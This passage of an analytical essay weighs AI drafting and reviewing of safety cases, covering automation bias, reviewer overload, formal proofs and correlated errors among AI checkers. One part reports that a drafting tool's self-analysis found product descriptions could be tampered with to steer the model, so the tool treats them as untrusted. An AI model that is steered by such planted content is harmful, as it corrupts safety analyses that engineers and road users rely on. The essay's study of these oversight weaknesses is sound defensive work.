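| e (exploration) | The share of effort left for finding missing hazards after checking the listed ones | 0.3 |
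| r (retention) | The share of their own findings that reviewers keep when AI didn't list them | 0.7 |
| t (time) | The share of the normal time left after managers shorten the schedule | 0.6 |

In Siddique's example, a person working alone finds 0.85 of the hazards and AI alone finds 0.65. Multiplying the four factors by 0.85 gives about 0.086, so the reviewer finds fewer than one in ten of the hazards that AI missed. If the product has 100 hazards, AI lists 65 and the reviewer adds three of the remaining 35. The total is 68, compared with the 85 the person would have found alone.

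Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

| Arrangement | Share found in the example |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, person reviews | 0.68 |
| People and AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 0.88 |
| People do the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references it | 0.84 |
| Person analyses first, AI then looks for gaps | 0.90 |

Siddique assumed the values of the four factors rather than measuring them. He describes them as plausible given research on automation bias, and says that measuring them is the most important next step. The 0.68 figure is therefore an illustration, and quoting it as the success rate of AI-assisted hazard analysis would be a mistake.

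Siddique states that AI would have to find at least 0.74 of the hazards for the draft-and-review arrangement to match the person alone, but his own formula gives about 0.84, which is almost as many as the person finds. The break-even share is (H − k) / (1 − k), where H is the share of hazards the person finds alone (0.85) and k is the share of AI's missed hazards that the reviewer finds (0.086).

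The other fault is that the comparison uses different numbers of people. The 0.88 for separate analyses comes from three people and AI, but the 0.85 for a person working alone and the 0.68 for reviewing a draft each involve only one person. With one person, Siddique's formula for separate analyses gives about 0.84, which removes the claimed advantage over working alone. With three reviewers, the draft-and-review figure rises to 0.73. Separate analyses still do much better than reviewing a draft when the number of people is the same.

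Even the corrected figure of 0.84 looks slightly too low, because the person's own list already contains 0.85 of the hazards, and adding a second list can't reduce that. The formula subtracts an amount for blind spots that people and AI share. It apparently counts them twice, because they are already part of the 15 per cent of hazards the person misses.

Some of the assumptions are also questionable. Setting e at 0.3 assumes that a reviewer with 30 per cent of the effort left for exploring finds 30 per cent as many missing hazards. But people usually find the obvious hazards first, so the first hour of searching should produce more than the fifth. The assumption that AI is worse than the person may also be wrong. In the trial with 50 doctors, the model alone did better than the doctors without it. If AI found 0.9 of the hazards in Siddique's example, draft and review together would find about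 0.91, more than the person working alone.

The formula also leaves out wrong entries. It counts only the hazards that someone finds, and assumes that reviewers keep all of the AI's correct findings. A reviewer who accepts a C2 rating for an empty car has found the hazard but rated it wrongly, and the formula would still give full credit.

If AI finds 65 per cent of the hazards and a person alone finds 85 per cent, a reviewer has to find 57 per cent of the hazards AI missed to do as well as someone who never saw the draft. That threshold depends only on the two starting figures, not on the four assumed factors. Researchers could run an experiment to test whether engineers reach it.

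### The Nimrod safety case

Approval can fail just as badly when people write all the documents. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes for the British government and published his review in 2009.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. When BAE Systems handed over its part of the work, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company hadn't made this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading the reports, and the ministry's team accepted it.

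Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the Nimrod accident. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. This resembles anchoring, although they started from the aircraft's reputation rather than a number from a machine.

The project had experienced engineers, a separate organisation to advise on the work and people with the authority to reject it, so it could have satisfied, on paper, a rule requiring a qualified person's approval. The warning signs were also easy to see, because anyone who went through the hazard list could have seen how many entries were open. Software that blocked safety cases with open hazards might have helped, unless someone under pressure had marked the hazards closed without resolving them.

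In Siddique's study, a person working alone found 85 per cent of the hazards, but Nimrod shows that people on a real project may be hurried or convinced that they already know the answer. A company deciding whether to use AI drafts should therefore compare them with the reviews it actually carries out, including the poor ones.

### More drafts than people can review

AI can make careless approval more likely by producing more work than reviewers have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer.

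By April 2026, developers were each writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
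| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. If careful reading had kept pace with the extra work, the number of reviews with comments would probably have risen too, although a reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to say about it.

Despite this, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed about the same. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

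One reading is that the missing human reviews weren't needed. Perhaps reviewers had rarely caught serious problems, or the automated reviews caught enough of them. The company may also have sent its riskier changes to people. On this view, requiring a person to check everything wastes time that engineers could spend on the difficult parts.

Alternatively, these measures may not detect the damage. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so it can stay high if they become more lenient. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and some defects take years to appear. He and colleagues consider their results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other harms.

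For safety documents, the second reading is more convincing. A software company finds many of its mistakes when a program crashes or a customer complains, but a wrong C2 rating causes no visible failure of that kind. If a hazard table has few corrections, that could mean the table is good or that nobody has looked at it closely.

Other software studies give mixed results on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers closed most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI without an explicit review. It also found that these pull requests got less scrutiny when they came from people who didn't own the code than when they came from core members, the opposite of what one would want. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often in AI-related projects,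 with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month. Reviewers don't seem to be wholly uncritical of AI's work, and the greater danger may be that they have too much of it to review.

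### What people learn from writing

Reviewing also gives engineers less practice in thinking through the system than writing the analysis would. Bloomfield argues that struggling with a difficult question helps people produce a good safety case, while struggling with awkward documents and tools gets in their way. He wants automation to reduce the second kind of struggle without removing the first.

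Bloomfield notes that an editorial problem can lead to a "Eureka" moment. For example, an engineer who struggles to write "the driver can stop the car" clearly might realise that the sentence is awkward because there may be no driver. If a model supplies a fluent sentence, the engineer loses that reason to stop and think.

The understanding is also useful after the document is finished. When the design changes or a car rolls away on a customer's driveway, someone has to work out which assumptions no longer hold. Bloomfield reads the safety principles of Britain's nuclear regulator to mean that a safety case is a way for an organisation to show it understands its plant. A company with a correct AI-drafted case could still fail that standard if none of its engineers could explain it.

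He also describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini for reasons to doubt the claims in a project report. They made useful suggestions but missed the reason he considered most important, finding only the general category it belonged to. He could notice the gap because he already had a view of what mattered. He warns that using AI in this way can reduce scrutiny, displace real thinking and become "somewhat addictive".

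This is an argument from experience, and Bloomfield himself calls for proper evaluation. Some engineers may learn more from criticising a draft than from filling in the same table again. A team could also use the hours it saves on writing to visit a workshop or test a brake. But it has to protect those hours, because a manager who sees a finished draft after ten minutes may reassign the time to another project.

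### Remedies for weak review

Before opening the draft, the engineer can list the situations in which the brake could release, rate each one, and then compare this list with the model's. An engineer who has already rated "car parked on a hill, nobody inside" as C3 is unlikely to accept the model's C2 without asking why the ratings differ.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Siddique cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing" measures, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, reduced reliance on bad advice, though the participants weren't analysing hazards. The 0.90 in Siddique's own model is weaker support because it rests on assumed values.

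That figure also assumes that the person has the full normal time for the first analysis. If that time falls by 15 per cent, and the share of hazards the person finds falls with it, as elsewhere in the model, the result drops from 0.90 to about 0.81. The person would have done better with the normal time and no AI. Analysing first therefore gives up much of the promised saving, and a company that wants both the saving and the benefit of analysing first may get neither. A reasonable compromise is to analyse first only for the judgements that matter most, such as the list of situations and the controllability ratings.

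One remedy is to plant known mistakes in a draft, including missing rows, and count how many the reviewer finds. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Planted errors might keep reviewers alert because they know there is something to find. Counting the errors they find also measures how well they catch errors, which none of the other remedies does by itself.

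Measuring a reviewer's catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the reviewer catches at least 86 per cent of such errors. To support a catch rate of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence, the reviewer would have to find 59 out of 59. The planted errors must also resemble the ones that models really make, such as an unstated assumption about who is in the car, rather than spelling mistakes.

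The medical trials used planted errors to reveal automation bias, so they don't show that planting errors improves later reviews. A planted error could also be left in the approved table, so the person who plants them has to keep a list and remove every one before anyone approves it.

Reviewing 300 rows at five minutes each takes 25 hours. A company could limit how many rows one person reviews in a day, or pause the drafting tool until reviewers catch up. A limit seems sensible because, in the study by He and colleagues, the number of reviews with comments stayed the same when the load doubled. They recommend setting targets for how thoroughly people review, alongside any target for output.

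But they didn't test a limit, and a reviewer allowed 60 rows a day could still rush through them all in one morning. Automating more of the review may not relieve the pressure either. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to help with reviews didn't report less difficulty in keeping up.

The reviewer writes a sentence explaining each important rating, such as "the driver may have left the car". This takes longer than clicking a button, and it gives an assessor something to question. If the people signing the Nimrod safety case had been required to give a reason for accepting each open hazard, they would at least have had to look at the list.

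There is no good evidence yet that reviewers catch more errors in AI drafts when they write down their reasons. This step could easily become another formality, since reviewers can copy the model's explanation or ask a chatbot for a new one. It is most likely to help if reviewers write their reasons before reading the model's, which is a form of analysing first.

**Warning the reviewer.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of one further remedy. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light colour for its advice on each case. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher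 than the other doctors' (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but the traffic light depended on ratings of the advice from three other language models. If all three shared the assumption that a driver was in the car, the C2 rating would get a green light and the engineer might check it less carefully than before. The trial also tested the two warnings together, so it can't show whether a general reminder that models make mistakes would have been enough. The doctors misled in the 2025 trial had already taken a 20-hour course on AI, which suggests that general awareness offers little protection.

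### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique argues that because of these problems, companies should qualify the whole workflow, including who does what, in which order and with how much time. Tool qualification assesses whether a tool's output is correct, or whether someone would catch its errors. But a plausible hazard list with a few omissions may not count as a malfunction, even though it can make the reviewer less likely to find what is missing.

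An assessor would ask which of the four arrangements the team used for each task and how much of the final analysis came from AI with only light editing. If AI wrote the draft and a person reviewed it, the team would need evidence that the AI was good enough to make up for the reviewer's narrower search. The assessor couldn't tell from the finished tables how the work was done, because a table from careful engineers may look identical to one from a hurried review.

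Siddique doesn't give a detailed test procedure, but a company could build one from existing methods. It could have engineers analyse several unfamiliar products of similar difficulty under each arrangement. Other experts, without knowing which arrangement had produced each table, would count the missed hazards and the wrong ratings that the engineers had accepted. A team claiming high confidence in its reviews under ISO 26262 would then have a measurement to support the claim.

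Such a test would be expensive, and the result might not apply after the company changed its model or gave reviewers less time. Siddique suggests that companies pool anonymous measurements, which would help smaller firms that can't run their own trials. Engineers who know they are in a test may also review more carefully than usual, so the company would have to keep planting errors in ordinary work to see whether the result lasts.

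## Whether software can do the checking

If qualified engineers miss many errors in AI drafts, a company might do better to have software check the drafts. The rule's last premise, that the checker must be a person, is false for at least one kind of output, a formal proof.

### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof is a mathematical argument in which every step follows explicit rules, so a computer can check it. Engineers write proofs about software in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq. Each contains a small checker that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof is valid. If a language model writes the proof, as in the system that *ProofSketcher* (2026) describes, nobody has to trust the model. When the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again.

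People would struggle to do this job. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. After its developers added one feature, proving the system correct again took about a person-year. Donaldson thinks problems of scale like this are the main reason such proofs have had little practical impact, and that AI might solve them. In his experience, the best models of late 2025 were much better at writing proofs than earlier models.

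*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct while researchers guided it and reviewed the result. But *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows that models still struggled to prove a typical theorem from seL4, so a company can't assume that a model will produce the proof it needs.

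### What a proof leaves to people

Suppose one requirement for the parking brake is "the brake never releases while the lock flag is set". The lock flag is a software value that means the brake should stay on. A model turns the requirement into a formal statement that, in every state the program can reach, the release command is false if the lock flag is true. The model then proves that the brake's code satisfies this statement, and the checker accepts the proof.

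Nobody needs to read the proof, but someone still has to ask several questions about the statement:

- **When does the program set the flag?** The statement doesn't say. A program that never sets the flag would satisfy it, and so would one that sets it ten seconds after the driver has left.
- **What does "releases" mean?** The statement covers only the command. Hot brake discs shrink as they cool, so a brake can lose its grip although the software never told it to release.
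- **What does the proof assume?** It might assume that no other controller can move the motor and that an electrical fault can't change the flag.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the first problem in general terms. A formal statement can be good enough to verify one program and still allow bad ones. The paper also points out that human experts can overlook subtle errors in such statements, so human review doesn't guarantee that they are correct. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a way of producing proofs with a language model in which a person reviews what the model is trying to prove and redirects the work when necessary.

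A test of lean-zip, a file-compression program, shows the value and limits of a proof. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that another AI agent then attacked the program with over 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. But the agent crashed the unverified part that reads archive files, and it found a serious memory error in the Lean software that the program runs on. A release note from Lean (2026) records a fix for the memory error.

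*SWE-Proof* (2026), which describes machine-checked repairs to real software, has similar limits. Its guarantee holds only if the assumptions are sound and the verified program matches the one that runs, and the proofs establish neither. The researchers also used a panel of language models to audit the formal statements, and they call its verdicts "evidence rather than proof".

So a company can have a program check the steps of a proof while its engineers concentrate on a one-line statement and a list of assumptions. This is an exception to the premise, but it covers little of a hazard analysis. For example, no set of rules allows a computer to derive C3 from the fact that people get out of parked cars.

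### Language models as reviewers

Another language model is the obvious candidate for checking whatever nobody can prove. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four assurance cases written by people in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that links each claim to the arguments and evidence supporting it. The models judged whether a reader could follow each argument, whether it had structural errors, whether it was clear and complete, and whether its reasons were strong enough. Three styles of prompt, each run five times, gave 960 reviews in total.

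The models gave every case a middling grade on average, but they rarely agreed on the details. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

One of the researchers then rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example review. Like AI-drafted hazard tables, its reviews were better in form than in substance. Averaged over the four criteria, they scored about 1.2 for explaining their findings, 1.9 for avoiding invented or false statements, and 2.7 for usefulness.

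One case, for an infusion pump, had two different goals labelled G3. The first had no supporting evidence, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged it. Gemini flagged both as lacking evidence, although the second had plenty. All four models missed some of the duplicate labels and unsupported claims. This is a poor result, because an ordinary program could list every duplicate label without error.

Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed. Their evidence is limited because there was no agreed list of the faults in each case, a single person did the rating, and the models are now old. But the study gives no reason to accept a model's approval in place of a person's.

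An older experiment suggests which errors an AI reviewer might miss. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reports the particle-accelerator study that Graydon and Lehman criticised and a second study on a drone's battery. GPT-3.5 completely missed 17 of the doubts that human analysts had raised, which was fewer than 15 per cent, but some of those 17 concerned unstated assumptions, such as whether the accelerator's safety system was monitoring the right signal. The driver in the parking-brake row is also an unstated assumption. Newer models may be better at this, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

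GPT-3.5 also suggested five plausible problems with the drone's battery that the researchers hadn't listed. One was that birds might attack the drone and force it to keep dodging, which does happen.

### A tool that analyses itself

Tetteh and colleagues also used STPA to analyse their own drafting tool, which blocks PDFs and emails while automatic checks are finding errors. In this analysis, which they call "meta-STPA", they treated the language model, the automatic checks, the block on exports and the engineer as controllers, and asked how each could act unsafely. They found that someone could tamper with the product description to steer the analysis, so the tool treats every description as untrusted. They also used the meta-STPA to derive eight principles for running the tool.

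Two strong Claude models covered all eight principles when they analysed the tool's design, while a weaker pair of models covered three. A company that relies on a tool to find its own weaknesses therefore depends on how good the underlying model is.

The tool has one useful defence against omissions. STPA defines four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For every command, the tool creates a space for each of the four, and the model has to fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also lists the controllers, and if it omits one, the tool creates no spaces for that controller's commands.

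The automatic checks deal mostly with form. They reject vague words such as "adequate" and references to standards that aren't on a list. A statement that the driver will press the pedal within two seconds is specific and measurable, so it could pass even if the car is empty. The block on exports therefore stops badly written analyses more reliably than false ones.

The checks also don't show whether an analysis is thorough. For the same three products, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per product and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No safety engineers scored the results, and Tetteh and colleagues call the tool "an aid to, not a replacement for, expert safety review".

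### Adding findings or replacing a review

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes AI reviewers that NVIDIA's engineers built to check the requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for cars. The reviewers look for requirements that are wrong, incomplete or inconsistent. They report problems but can't edit anything, and an engineer decides what to do about each report. NVIDIA tunes them to miss as few defects as possible, even if this means more false alarms.

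Di Miscio and Saracino classify the tool under ISO 26262 as TI2 and TD1. They rate it TD1 because they are confident that other parts of the process would catch its mistakes. They therefore expect TCL1, which requires no tool qualification, on the condition that nobody uses the tool as the "sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate. NVIDIA argues that people reviewed the requirements with the tool's help.

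This condition is sensible, but it may be hard to keep. Di Miscio and Saracino justify the tool partly by the time manual checking would take. Checking documents against each other involves tens of millions of pairs, which would take people tens of thousands of working days. If nobody would have looked at most of those pairs anyway, the AI reviewer can only add to what people find. But if engineers used to check some pairs and stop because the tool reports no problems, the tool has replaced a human review.

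These two uses give different results. Suppose 100 requirements are wrong. An engineer who reads everything would catch 80 of them, and an AI reviewer would catch 30.

- **The AI adds findings.** The engineer still reads everything and leaves 20 errors. If the AI's misses are unrelated to the engineer's, it finds six of these and 14 remain. If it finds none of them, 20 remain, as before.
- **The AI's silence replaces the review.** The engineer reads only what the AI flags. At least 70 errors remain.

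A mediocre tool helps when it adds to an existing review and does great harm when it replaces one. To justify adding the tool, a company has to show that its findings are worth engineers' time. To justify replacing a review, the company has to show that the AI catches at least as many errors of every kind that the review used to catch. This is why DO-178C requires a company to qualify a tool that replaces a required review. Di Miscio and Saracino give no figures for how many defects their reviewers find, so their account could support only adding AI to an existing review.

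Having the AI add findings also carries a risk. If the engineer expects the AI to help and so catches only 60 errors instead of 80, 28 remain after the AI adds its findings, which is more than would remain without the AI. Di Miscio and Saracino list this kind of complacency among the risks.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

NVIDIA's longer-term plan is to let AI draft requirements too, with AI reviewers checking the drafts and people supervising both. A company might also hope to replace a human reviewer with two AI reviewers. Whether this works depends on how often the two miss the same errors.

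Two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors, like Roth and Weber, miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) together if their misses are unrelated. If they miss exactly the same errors, they miss 20 per cent together, and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share each misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

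Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations by asking models which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The average was only 0.07 between leading models and much smaller ones. The table applies these figures to the two checkers.

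| Checkers | Correlation (r) | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 0 | 4% |
| A leading model and a small one | 0.07 | 5% |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 13% |
| Identical misses | 1 | 20% |

With leading models, the second checker would let through more than three times as many errors as you would expect from the simple multiplication. The correlations come from judging chatbot answers. Nobody has measured them for hazard tables, where they may be higher or lower.

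Pairing a strong model with a weak one isn't an easy solution, because the weak one makes many more mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues had models vote, a panel of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time. A larger panel that included small models had more varied errors but was right only 91.5 per cent of the time.

Other studies have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

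Kim and colleagues also showed that a model marking another model's work accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

Yu and colleagues found low agreement between models, but that doesn't contradict this. Two reviewers can grade a safety case differently and still overlook the same unsupported claim.

### Should the rule relax as models improve?

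The best argument for relaxing the rule is that human reviewers make mistakes too, as the experiment with radiologists and the Nimrod safety case showed. If an AI reviewer caught more errors than a company's engineers do, requiring the engineers to do the checking would make the product less safe.

An AI reviewer's performance is also easier to measure than an engineer's. A company can test the model overnight on thousands of planted errors, far more than an engineer could check, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The model doesn't get tired after 200 rows. If the results were good, engineers could stop reading routine entries and spend their time on the difficult ones. Models have improved quickly at writing proofs, so a rule based on the weaknesses of older models could stay in force after those weaknesses are gone.

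A detection rate covers only the errors that someone thought to plant. An AI reviewer might find 95 per cent of the wrong ratings in a test, but without a complete list of a real product's hazards, nobody can calculate what share of the missing hazards it would find. Human reviewers have the same problem, but an engineer can walk around the car, talk to a mechanic or remember an accident, while a second model may have learned from much the same text as the first. A company that replaces its engineers with AI reviewers could lose the checker whose mistakes differ most from the drafter's.

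Accountability is a weaker reason for having a person check every row. Someone has to answer for the result, but engineers already answer for compiled software without reading the compiler's output line by line, because they have good evidence that the compiler works. A person could approve an AI-reviewed table in the same way if there were similar evidence for the AI reviewer. So accountability requires a named approver, but how much that person must read depends on how reliable the other checks are.

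It therefore makes sense to relax the rule one task at a time. Software can already check the steps of a formal proof, find duplicate labels, add up the ratings in a HARA row and compare a list of dependencies with a specification. Each of these tasks has a definite right answer that a conventional program can find. However, there is no good evidence yet that an AI reviewer alone can decide who might be in the car, what is missing from the table or whether a formal statement means what the engineers intended.

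A company that wants to go further could have engineers check a random sample of the rows that an AI reviewer has passed. This takes less time than checking every row, but it gives less assurance than one might expect. If the AI passes 1,000 rows and engineers find no errors in a sample of 100, as many as 28 of the 1,000 could still be wrong, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that fewer than five are wrong, the engineers would have to check about 450 rows without finding an error. They would still have to search for missing hazards separately, because a sample contains only rows already in the table.
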